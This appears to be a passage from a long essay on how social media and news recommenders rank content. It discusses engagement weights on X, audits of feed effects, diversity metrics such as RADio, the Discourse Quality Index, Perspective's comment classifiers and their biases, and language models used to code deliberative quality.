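Post B leads because people are nearly four times as likely to reply to it as to Post A. With the later weight, the same small chance that the user will dismiss Post B lowers its score by 0.123 instead of 0.095, and Post A moves ahead. The increase in the weight on likes to 0.708 would widen Post A's lead.

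If the user and both authors follow each other, however, the reply weight is 20 and Post B leads again, by 0.507 to 0.192. Under Facebook's 2018 point system, Post B would have won by 0.99 to 0.39 if we count only likes, reshares and comments and treat every comment as significant. None of these versions of the formula includes any information about which post explains the budget.

### What Twitter's ranking chose in 2023

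Real feeds could still turn out well if people mostly reacted to good posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For the study, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the ideological leaning and any hostility towards the party they opposed, and said how the tweet made them feel about each side.

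The comparison holds constant whom each person follows at that moment. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but users might have chosen to follow emotional people.

Tweets in the ranked list expressed more anger than those in the newest-first list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings in the newest-first list. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm had picked, by 0.17. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and labels from the language model GPT-4 produced similar results to the participants' own ratings.

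The audit also separates revealed preferences, which researchers or platforms infer from behaviour such as clicking or staying on the site, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so their behaviour seemed to favour it. When Milli and colleagues asked, people liked the ranked tweets only slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the newest-first list.

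### Ranking by what people say they want

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own selection.

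The list based on stated preferences was less partisan than Twitter's almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. People's feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the two lists. A feed built from stated preferences may therefore be more pleasant but give people less contact with opposing views, which would limit its benefit for deliberation.

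The pool of tweets was tiny, though, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it. People might welcome civil tweets from opponents if a platform searched for them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

By contrast, Agan and colleagues found that engagement ranking on Facebook showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this effect. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, while racial and religious favouritism is more automatic. If so, ranking by stated preference will reduce racial and religious favouritism but reinforce political favouritism.

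The audit has other limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every tweet, although they would normally scroll past many. The study also covers a short period under a ranking formula that X has since replaced. Its results are good evidence of what an engagement objective can do, but weaker evidence of what X's feed does now.

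### Later studies of X

A more recent audit compared feeds with users' general values rather than their opinions of each post. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users using a standard scale of 19 values, from humility to hedonism. They scored the posts in each person's ranked feed and in their feed of followed accounts on the same scale. Posts that conflicted with a person's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts that matched them. The researchers found that users engage more with content they disagree with, and that the algorithm treats that engagement as interest.

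This supports Milli and colleagues' result with a different measure, but it isn't necessarily bad for democracy. Cohen and Fung's diversity condition calls for good chances to hear views one doesn't share, and a feed that matched each user's values would fail it. The Stanford team accepts that its remedy, a browser extension that re-ranks posts by the user's values, could produce feeds that echo personal taste. The effect on deliberation depends on whether the conflicting posts contain arguments or provocations, which a value score alone can't determine.

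Unlike audits, which compare lists of posts, experiments can measure how the lists affect people. In a study summarised by Nature Asia (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed. People who received the ranked feed used the platform more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists. The ranked feed showed more conservative and activist posts and placed traditional news outlets lower. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had very little effect on their views or the accounts they followed.

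In an earlier experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of some users for up to three months and detected no significant effect on affective polarisation, the dislike people feel for supporters of the other party. The two experiments used different platforms and measured different attitudes, so their results do not contradict each other. As Milli and colleagues note, the Facebook study also could not measure the effects of a ranking rule changing what people post, which is the process the Polish party described.

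### The case for engagement

Engagement has real advantages as a ranking objective. Platforms can record it in every language and on every topic, including many for which no company would ever pay a panel of raters. A model can also learn from behaviour recorded only hours earlier, which helps it rank the day's news. Any replacement would also have to bring in enough revenue. In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) want platforms to abandon the present objective, but they expect companies to drop any change that loses too many advertising views.

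Engagement also predicts some of what people want. Ovadya and Thorburn criticise its "bias toward division" but call it an often effective proxy. Twitter's engineers wrote on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine-learning software, that, according to surveys and usage data, people were more satisfied, had more conversations and returned more often when the best tweets came first. A company's report on its own product is weak evidence, but the 2023 audit also found a small overall preference for ranked tweets.

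The deeper argument for ranking by engagement is that it respects people's choices. Reading a post takes time, whereas a survey answer takes almost no effort and may describe the person someone would like to be. If someone says they want in-depth reporting and then spends an hour on arguments about immigration, both are evidence of what they want, and the platform needs a reason to trust only what they said. A company that overrides people's behaviour to make them better citizens is also exercising the kind of authority that Lazar thinks it lacks. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by people's stated preferences, posts from political opponents largely disappeared from the feed.

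This argument is strong against a platform that puts its own taste in place of its users'. It is weaker as a defence of the particular weights, because the people who replied to Post B did not decide that a reply should count ten times as much as a like.

### Choices that the feed has shaped

The argument from choice depends on treating behaviour as evidence of preferences that people already had. Gauthier and colleagues' results make this hard to defend. The ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, and they largely kept following them when the ranking stopped, so the chronological feed then showed posts from accounts the algorithm had helped them find. A platform that compared the two feeds at this point would find people apparently choosing the same material without ranking, although the ranking had helped to create that choice.

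The same loop complicates the 2023 audit. Milli and colleagues warn that the newest-first list depends on whom people follow, and that people are more likely to follow accounts the ranked feed has shown them. People who post also learn which posts get distributed, so both lists may contain angrier posts than they would have under a different rule. The measured gap between the two lists could therefore understate the ranking's effect over several years.

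A platform arguably can't justify its ranking only by pointing to behaviour that the ranking helped to produce. Survey answers aren't necessarily people's real preferences either, since they also reflect what people have been reading, and every preference has some history. The platform needs either evidence that its ranking hasn't influenced, such as an experiment with people who are new to the feed, or a standard that doesn't depend on what users currently want, such as deliberative criteria.

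### Which deliberative conditions engagement can register

Engagement most closely matches what Cohen and Fung call communicative power, the chance to find others who share a concern and act with them. People do this partly through replies, follows and private shares, all of which X weights more heavily than likes. Tenants of the same landlord who answer one another's posts will tend to see more of each other's posts. The formula would equally help a group organising to harass someone, so how well engagement matches communicative power depends on who is talking.

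Engagement ranking can also serve the diversity condition unintentionally. Because people react to opponents, an engagement feed can contain more of their posts than a feed built from stated preferences. But it tends to select opponents' angriest posts, and a reader who sees only those learns that the other side is hostile without learning the reasons for its views.

Engagement ranking is even worse for access to reliable information. The formula counts a like for a false claim the same as a like for the correction, and in Gauthier and colleagues' study the ranked feed moved traditional news outlets down. Reports and "not interested" clicks don't reliably measure accuracy, since people also use them on true statements they dislike. The formula doesn't measure civility either, because it counts a reply that insults someone the same as one that answers their argument.

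The score doesn't measure some deliberative conditions at all. Each prediction concerns one viewer and one post, so the sum doesn't show whether speakers had an equal chance of reaching an audience. It also leaves out people who are affected by a debate but don't use the platform, although Habermas's condition of inclusion covers them. Even for users, the logs omit many of the effects deliberation is supposed to have. Someone who spends forty seconds reading an opponent's argument and begins to doubt their own view may leave the same record as someone who spends the same time getting annoyed.

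## Diversity measures for news recommenders

An engagement score applies to one reader and one post, so it can't show whether the reader's list contains more than one side of an argument. Researchers have built measures of whole lists mainly for news sites, where editors control the supply of articles and software picks a few for each reader.

The usual measure of diversity in computing is intra-list distance, the average difference between the items on a list, judged by topic or wording. It works well for someone who searches for "orange" and may want the fruit, the colour or the phone company. But it can mislead when applied to political news. An article about football and one about gardening are far apart by this measure, while an article for a rent cap and one against it are close together because they share most of their words. *Recommenders with a Mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues,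 2021) instead derives its measures from theories of democracy.

### From models of democracy to five measures

Vrijenhoek and colleagues built on a 2019 article by team member Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam, which describes what a news recommender should do under four models of democracy. A liberal recommender helps people follow their own interests, including cat videos. A participatory one gives citizens what they need to participate actively and shows the main opinions in proportion to their support. A deliberative one presents competing views on topics under public debate side by side, in an impartial tone. A critical one gives prominence to marginalised people and allows expressions of anger. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the models better than the others and leave the choice to each media organisation.

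Each model implies a different setting on five measures.

| Measure | What it describes | How the 2021 version calculates it | Value for a deliberative recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | How closely a list matches what the user has read before, in topic or complexity | Divergence between the categories in the user's reading history and those in the list | None set |
| Fragmentation | How far different users see different news stories | One minus the overlap between two users' ranked lists of stories, averaged over all pairs | Low |
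| Activation | How emotional the articles are | Average strength of sentiment in the list minus that of all available articles, divided by two | Low |
| Representation | How the list divides its space among opinions | Divergence between each opinion's share of the list and its share of a reference | Equal shares, so a divergence from an equal split close to 0 |
| Alternative voices | How often people from minority or marginalised groups appear | Share of the available mentions of such people that reach the list, divided by the same share for everyone else | Medium in 2021, none set in 2024 |

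If a list includes 10% of the available mentions of minority people and 20% of the available mentions of everyone else, its score for alternative voices is 0.5. By this formula, a score above 1 means that minority people make up a larger share of the mentions in the list than of all available mentions, although one sentence in the 2021 paper states the reverse.

A deliberative recommender needs both low fragmentation and equal representation. If one neighbour reads a balanced pair of articles about rents and another reads a balanced pair about fisheries, the articles give them no shared issue to debate. Representation comes closest to Cohen and Fung's diversity condition, but that condition concerns a person's chances to hear other views anywhere, while the measure covers only what one site displayed.

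### RADio: one calculation for all five

The original scores were hard to compare because activation ran from −1 to 1, calibration ran from 0 to infinity, and only fragmentation took the order of the list into account. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues introduced a common framework in *RADio* (2022) and extended it in 2024. For every measure, one chooses a property of the articles, such as the viewpoint they express, and calculates how far its distribution in the recommended list is from a chosen reference distribution.

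Readers are less likely to see items further down, so RADio gives the article at rank *r* a weight of 1/*r*. The share of viewpoint *x* in the list is then

$$Q(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in x} 1/r_i}{\sum_{i} 1/r_i}$$

where the upper sum covers the articles that express *x* and the lower sum covers the whole list. To compare *Q* with the reference *P*, RADio uses the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far each distribution lies from their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

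$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}$$

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The 2021 version used the simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence for calibration and representation. That divergence changes when *P* and *Q* are swapped, has no upper limit, and becomes very large when a list leaves out a viewpoint that the reference contains.

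### Five articles and two viewpoints

Suppose a news site recommends five articles about a proposed rent cap. The first, second and fourth support the cap, and the third and fifth oppose it. If every article counts the same, supporting articles make up 60% of the list. If each article is instead discounted to 1 divided by its position, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, which add up to 2.28. The supporting articles account for 1.75 of this, or 77%, because they take the top two places.

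Suppose also that 75% of the site's articles on the subject that day support the cap, that the parties in favour hold 60% of the seats in parliament, and that 40% of the population agree with them.

| Reference | Share in favour | Divergence, all ranks equal | Divergence, with rank discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day's articles | 75% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Parliament | 60% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Equal split | 50% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
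| Population | 40% | 0.17 | 0.32 |

If the editors accept any divergence up to 0.1, the discounted list passes when compared with the day's articles and fails the other comparisons. Without the discount, the list fails against the day's articles but passes against parliament and the equal split. The 0.1 limit, like the rest of the example, is invented, because RADio is not meant to supply thresholds.

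The discount also produces an odd definition of an equal split. Five articles come closest to one when one side has the first and last places, with 53% of the weight, and the other has the three in between, with 47%. Whether this is fair depends on how many people scroll past the first headline, which a site could check in its own logs before adopting the weights.

### Choosing the reference

The choice depends partly on the model of democracy. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use the proportions in the available articles for a participatory recommender, invert those proportions for a critical one, and use an equal split for a deliberative one. The equal split fits the idea that an argument deserves a hearing regardless of how many people already accept it.

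However, an equal split depends on how one counts viewpoints. If two parties support the rent cap and one opposes it, supporters get two-thirds of the space when each party has an equal share, but half when each position does. The formula treats all categories as equally different, so it doesn't account for the similarity between two left-wing parties. Equal shares can also conflict with access to reliable information. For example, an equal split on whether a vaccine causes autism would give half the list to a refuted claim.

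The day's articles are the easiest reference to obtain, but comparing recommendations with them measures only what the software did with the newsroom's output, not bias in that output. If three-quarters of a paper's coverage favours one side, a list that repeats the imbalance scores almost perfectly. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in *RADio* and suggest outside references, such as the distribution of parties in government or the articles of competitors and state-funded media. Official figures are harder for a publisher to manipulate, but they change only at elections and leave out views that no party holds. A reference based on the population's views would need a new poll for each question.

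Some researchers keep the available articles as the reference and aim for a high divergence from them. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a recommender that samples articles towards a target distribution. Its evaluation treats a large divergence from the dataset as a success because the articles in the dataset don't mention the parties equally. But a list can also diverge by being more one-sided than the available articles. If 75% of those articles favour the rent cap, the divergence is 0.22 for an equally split list and 0.37 for a list entirely in favour, so the one-sided list would score better. Measuring the distance from an equal split instead avoids this error.

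Activation has the same weakness in RADio. In 2021, a low score meant that the list was calmer than the supply. In RADio, it means that the list is about as emotional as the supply, however emotional that is. The 2024 table still gives "low" as the deliberative value, so a tabloid's recommender could meet it with a list about as emotional as the tabloid's articles overall.

### Finding viewpoints and people in text

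All of this depends on software being able to identify which viewpoint an article expresses. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on MIND, a public dataset of a million users' activity on Microsoft News over six weeks in 2019. Their software grouped articles about the same event, rated how strong each article's sentiment was, and picked out the names of people and organisations. It then looked up the names in Wikidata, a public database, to find politicians and parties.

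Mentions of political actors thus served as a proxy for viewpoints, so an article that quotes a minister only to rebut them still adds to the minister's share. To measure alternative voices, the software counted a named person as a minority voice if it found no Wikipedia page for them. It would therefore count an unknown white shopkeeper but not Barack Obama. The researchers call this rule "largely oversimplified". More direct methods also carry risks. Software that guesses gender usually allows only two answers and so misclassifies transgender people, and a count of mentions ignores whether the article treats the person as a speaker or a suspect.

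Sentiment is a weak proxy for activation too. The 2021 paper assumes that strongly emotional text produces strong emotions in readers, and that these make readers more willing to act. But a sober report on a famine can score higher than a calmly worded slander because it uses more strongly negative words, even if the slander does more to make readers act.

The results reflect these difficulties. Topic calibration, which needs only the labels that MIND supplies, clearly separated the trained recommenders from the simple baselines. On representation, four trained recommenders scored between 0.12 and 0.14, and a list of the most-clicked articles scored 0.13. A random selection scored 0.26, although random articles should on average resemble the supply they come from. Any short list differs from its supply by chance, so no score was zero, but the trained recommenders' lists were just as short,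 so length doesn't explain why the random selection scored higher. Nobody could check the software's output for these articles because no correct answers existed.

Smaller decisions also affect the scores. When the researchers replaced broad topics such as sport with finer ones such as baseball, average calibration scores rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8 for the same recommendations. The same name can also refer to different measures. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses "alternative voices" for the difference between the frames in a set of articles and those in the user's reading history. Frames are the angles from which articles present an issue, so a publisher could improve that score without quoting any members of a minority.

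### What readers did with diverse lists

Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, tested a diverse list on real readers. They built a Swiss news app that drew on outlets across the political spectrum and hid which outlet published each article. For five weeks, one group received articles from the whole spectrum, with slightly more from the centre. Another received articles that matched their own politics, and a control group received the newest articles first. The final sample had 28, 35 and 88 people in these groups, respectively.

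The app estimated each article's political position from its readers, without analysing the text. Users answered more than 20 political questions, and the app gave each article the average position of the people who read it for more than ten seconds, with extra weight for those who liked it. The label therefore describes an article's readers, but a manual check of 100 articles found that the labels largely matched the content.

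People in the diverse group read articles further from their own position, at an average distance of 0.43, compared with 0.35 in the control group and 0.21 in the matched group. They used the app about as much as the others and found the news about as useful. They also agreed more strongly that they could relate to opinions different from their own. Political knowledge and participation did not differ between the groups.

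The finding about tolerance is fragile. The statistical model lets the effect vary with political position, and its coefficients imply that the diverse list raised tolerance by about 1.4 points among the most conservative users and lowered it by about 1.1 points among the most liberal. The researchers measured tolerance with a single question, asked only at the end, and they dropped 114 of their 265 recruits, mostly for using the app too little. The groups also did not differ in how diverse they thought their news was. The target was participatory in Helberger's terms, since it favoured the centre, where most of the articles lay.

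The same research group then ran an experiment during a state election in Lower Saxony, Germany, and published it as *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023). *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, a poster on the results by Lischka, Heitz and colleagues (2023), reports that 65 people received political news as outlets published it and 78 received a list that prioritized news about small parties. The second group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and other small parties. The groups differed in their knowledge of the Liberals and the far right, but not in their party preferences. More people voted for the Social Democrats in one group than in the other, but existing party preferences explained the gap.

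For a deliberative theorist this is a fairly good result, because people learned about more of the options and the software didn't steer their votes. It is little evidence about argument, though, because the recommender sorted political articles by whether they mentioned majority parties, minority parties or neither, according to Informfully's documentation, *Deliberative Diversity*. The choice of reference distribution matters here too. The listed parties' results in that election ranged from 3% to 33%, so giving parties more equal shares of a recommendation list moves it away from how people voted.

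Larger studies have tested whether readers accept diverse lists. Mulder, Inel and Oosterman tested viewpoint-diverse recommendations with more than 2,000 users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator, and found them willing to read such articles. How the site presented the articles also influenced what people read. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) compared three ways of diversifying a large live recommender at the publisher DPG Media and found that clicks went up. Two of the methods used intra-list distance, so the study shows that a publisher can add variety without losing readers, but not that readers will click on opposing views.

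### Auditing a list and building one

Publishers had asked for something like the five measures. BBC staff wrote in 2021 that they needed metrics for the values in their editorial guidelines, and staff at the German broadcaster ZDF found public values harder to evaluate than accuracy. Three of RADio's designers worked at the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nederland, and one of them was also at the University of Amsterdam. Even so, Vrijenhoek and colleagues presented RADio in 2024 as an evaluation tool to use alongside existing metrics.

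They would like recommenders to optimize the measures directly, but a divergence is calculated for a whole list, so it can't serve as a label or a weight for single articles. It could work as a constraint during re-ranking, with the system choosing articles so that each user's lists approach the target over some weeks. This would suit the news better than forcing balance into every list, since on some days only one side has said anything new.

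A constraint would also give people a reason to exploit the proxies. If mentioning a small party raises an article's ranking, writers can add the party's name. The researchers warn of this and of "ethics-washing", in which a company keeps a meaningless metric as a formality.

### The agonist objection

The deliberative settings favour articles that are calm and balanced. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticises this preference using agonism, a theory associated mainly with the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe holds that some political conflicts have no rational solution. For example, liberty and equality conflict, and every settlement between them favours one side. A society that presents its settlement as the reasonable one makes everyone who rejects it look unreasonable. On this view, a rule that good contributions must be dispassionate is itself an exercise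 of power over people with reason to be angry.

Agonists want conflict within limits. Mouffe distinguishes enemies, who deny each other's right to take part, from adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other as legitimate. In the article's pandemic example, a recommender should carry passionate attacks on vaccination policy or lockdowns, but not claims that those in power are criminals out to harm the population. A high activation score is therefore no better a target than a low one, because enough provocation on one subject could turn adversaries into enemies. The article discusses estimating how much provocation each reader can take, but no one can yet do this reliably, and it would require even more data about readers. The article also concedes that someone has to enforce the distinction between adversary and enemy, which gives them the kind of power agonists distrust.

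Deliberative theorists reply that Mouffe attacks a position they don't hold. Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, points out that deliberative theorists now widely accept disagreement as an outcome and many styles of speech as a means. Critics often aim at Habermas's "ideal speech situation", in which everyone may speak and question anything, free of coercion. Habermas never meant it as a set of rules for real discussions, and has called that reading a "persistent misunderstanding". Hammond understands deliberative democracy as a political culture in which citizens expect power to be justified. This culture produces public debate marked by lasting dissent, and Habermas himself describes democratic politics as "fundamentally agonal".

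This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't justify the activation setting. The 2021 paper derives low activation from a deliberative model that aims at consensus and prefers a rational tone, which is roughly the position Hammond says deliberative democrats do not hold. Habermas thinks that to argue is to contradict, and an angry article can contradict with reasons. A publisher that follows him could drop the target for activation and keep those for fragmentation and representation. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) instead proposes giving two opposed groups more moderate news so that they agree more. Agonists would object to that plan, and so could Habermas, since it treats disagreement as a fault to repair.

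Part of Mouffe's criticism also applies to representation. Somebody has to list the viewpoints before each can be given an equal share, and a view that isn't on the list gets no share, while its absence doesn't affect the score. When software uses parties as a stand-in for opinions, the list includes only the parties it can recognise. Tenants who want to abolish private renting, and have no party behind them, would be missing from a perfectly balanced set of articles about the rent cap. They could object under Hammond's version of deliberative democracy, in which citizens are expected to challenge what everyone else takes for granted. A publisher could partly address the objection by publishing its list of viewpoints and letting readers propose additions.

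## Scoring comments for reasons and respect

A news site could give every viewpoint equal space and still fill the page with slogans and insults. Diversity measures count which sides appear, but not whether anyone gives reasons or answers an opponent, as Cohen and Fung's civility norm requires. Political scientists have measured reason-giving and responses to opponents in parliaments for more than twenty years by having people read and code speeches. Software now assigns similar codes to online comments, producing one number per comment that a platform can use directly in a ranking score.

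### The Discourse Quality Index

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) derived the Discourse Quality Index from Habermas's rules for fair argument. A coder reads one speech at a time and codes only the parts that make a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. The table gives the seven categories and how often two coders agreed on them. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means the coders agreed no more than they would by guessing and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

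| Category | Codes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if others disrupt the speaker, 1 if not | 100% | – |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason, 1 a reason with no clear link to the demand, 2 one complete justification, 3 two or more | 73% | 0.62 |
| Content of justification | 0 group interests, 1 neutral, 2 the common good | 88–100% | 0.78–0.84 |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0 only negative remarks, 1 implicit respect, 2 at least one positive remark | 88% | 0.75 |
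| Respect for others' demands | As for groups | 89% | 0.84 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignores them, 1 belittles them, 2 neutral, 3 values them | 89% | 0.56 |
| Constructive politics | 0 no attempt at compromise, 1 a proposal for some other debate, 2 a mediating proposal for this one | 100% | – |

The figures come from a House of Commons debate on women's issues in February 1998. Two of the index's designers separately coded its 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. Three of the items were easy to agree on, because no speaker complained of interruptions, none offered a compromise, and all mentioned group interests. Without those three items, the rate is 87%.

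The coders agreed least often on the level of justification, the category closest to giving reasons. One MP argued that taxing husbands and wives separately would give abused women the courage to leave, which counted as a complete justification. Another hinted that without receipts people might spend their childcare allowance on washing machines, which counted as incomplete. A justification can be complete even if the speaker leaves out a step that everyone in the debate would understand, so the coder has to know what the audience knows.

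The index leaves out sincerity, although Habermas requires it, because coders can't observe what a speaker really wants. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, also warn that coders can agree with one another even if the index isn't valid. According to Bächtiger and Lindell, research on deliberation has not produced threshold values that separate high quality from low, which makes it hard to turn Habermas's demand for enough deliberation into a minimum score.

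### Perspective

Hand coding is slow, so researchers looked for faster substitutes. Oswald found that an automatic toxicity score combined with comment length corresponded to hand-coded quality in Reddit discussions. In *Automating the analysis of online deliberation*, length correlated with argumentation, and toxicity scores correlated with respect. Other tools predict many qualities and combine them. For example, AQuA (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives each post an additive score.

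The most widely used classifiers belong to Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Its users included *The New York Times*. Perspective began by scoring comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

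Jigsaw later added seven "bridging" attributes: affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal story, reasoning and respect. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reproduces Jigsaw's definitions. Affinity means mentioning shared interests or outlooks, and compassion means showing concern for other people's feelings. Curiosity means trying to clarify something or asking a follow-up question. The Discourse Quality Index would skip such questions because they make no demand. Nuance means including several points of view, and reasoning means making specific or well-reasoned points.

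Jigsaw trained three experimental classifiers of this kind, for curiosity, personal stories and constructiveness, according to its model card. A constructive comment makes well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation. For each classifier, three to ten paid raters read each of several thousand comments and marked whether it had the attribute. The comment's label was the share of raters who said yes. Jigsaw then trained a version of its language model PaLM 2 to predict the labels from the text. In tests on comments held back from training, the constructiveness classifier scored a constructive comment above an unconstructive one about 86% of the time. The figures were 87% for curiosity and 96% for personal stories.

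The classifier therefore predicts whether a reader would consider a comment well reasoned. A rater can give that label without checking the facts or the logic, so a confident paragraph with invented statistics may well receive it.

### Re-ranking comments on two articles

In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, Jigsaw researchers Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) tested the classifiers on 460 American news readers, divided into four groups. Everyone saw ten comments on a *New York Times* guide to restaurants and ten on a political opinion piece called "The Politics of Delusion Have Taken Hold". One group saw comments in the order the newspaper displayed them. The other three groups saw the ten comments on each article that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories, respectively.

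On the political article, ranking comments by curiosity or constructiveness raised their average rating for informativeness from 2.13 to about 2.7 out of four, and for trustworthiness from 1.89 to about 2.3. Readers also found the comments more interesting and thought hostile replies somewhat less likely. Ranking by constructiveness made commenters seem more favourable to Republican voters, and no ranking made them seem less favourable to either party. Ranking by personal stories had no significant effect. On the restaurant article, ranking by personal stories or constructiveness made the comments seem more informative, but ranking by curiosity didn't help, since people wanted to know where to eat.

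The gains in informativeness and trust remain statistically significant after correcting for testing eight outcomes, but most of the other effects do not. Readers spent only a minute or two on each set and wrote nothing themselves, so the experiment measured impressions of a discussion rather than its quality. The re-ranked sets also left out replies, where people answer each other. Several readers complained about long comments, especially in the constructiveness group, and one found it "a little exhausting to read it all".

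Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will switch it off after 31 December and won't help users move to another service, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its influence will continue through Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, which was trained on data that Jigsaw released and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

### Wording, context and dialect

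Perspective scores each text without its context. The same sentence may be an insult to a stranger or a joke between friends, and people may quote a slur to condemn it. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that the toxicity classifier flags replies that argue against hate speech and misses hatred expressed in polite words. It did poorly at finding tweets by members of Congress that human coders called uncivil, with a best F1 score of 0.33. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the relevant items with few false alarms.) Perspective also used only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. If a long comment opened with a complaint and ended with evidence, its score would have reflected only the complaint.

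The errors affect some speakers more than others. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments written in African-American English, and another that found the same for comments describing encounters with racism. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Outsiders can measure these gaps but can't explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were.

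Most of this evidence concerns toxicity, and the seven bridging attributes may behave differently. But they are also scored from the text alone and depend on raters' impressions, so they probably have a similar bias, though no one has tested for it. If a feed ranked posts by civility, it could push a tenant's plain, angry description of a landlord's racism far down the feed, even though Cohen and Fung want the public sphere to carry this kind of information.

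Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard collection of texts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Such a change would have altered how a newspaper using the score ranked its comments, even if no one there had decided to change the ranking policy.

### Language models as coders

General-purpose language models can follow a written codebook and take earlier messages into account, which addresses some of these complaints. Bosley (2025), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, had models from OpenAI and Google apply the Discourse Quality Index to parliamentary debates. The models' reliability was comparable to that of human coders, and their accuracy stopped improving after about 25 to 50 worked examples.

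Online comments are harder to score. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 50 automatic measures with human coding of 3,862 comments on news videos. Newer methods generally did better, though how much better depended on the concept. The human coders agreed fairly well about incivility, with a score of 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. They agreed much less about rationality, defined as giving reasons or background information, where alpha was 0.23.

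The models had similar trouble. According to the study's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, GPT-4o found only 19% of the comments that people had coded as rational, although 80% of its picks were correct. Llama 3.1 found 36% of them with a short prompt. With instructions taken almost word for word from the human codebook, it found 93%, but two-thirds of its picks were wrong. The amount of reasoning Llama found therefore depended on how the prompt was worded.

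Those models date from 2024, but the difficulty remains with newer ones. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two human annotators and two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, coded the same discussion turns.

| Weighted kappa | Between the two people | Between the two models | Between a person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03–0.32 |
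| Appeal to the common good | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Respect | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.25–0.70 |
| Replying to a specific earlier point | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.27–0.59 |

Respect is the easiest to agree on and justification the hardest, as in the study of news comments. The last row is a reason for caution about the popular shortcut of treating agreement between different models as a sign that a codebook is reliable. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) does this, though it also compares the scores with other indicators of quality. The two models above agreed closely about which turns answered an earlier point, while the people did not agree with each other or, in some pairings, with the models. The models may be right, but they learned from overlapping text, so their agreement could also come from a shared mistake.

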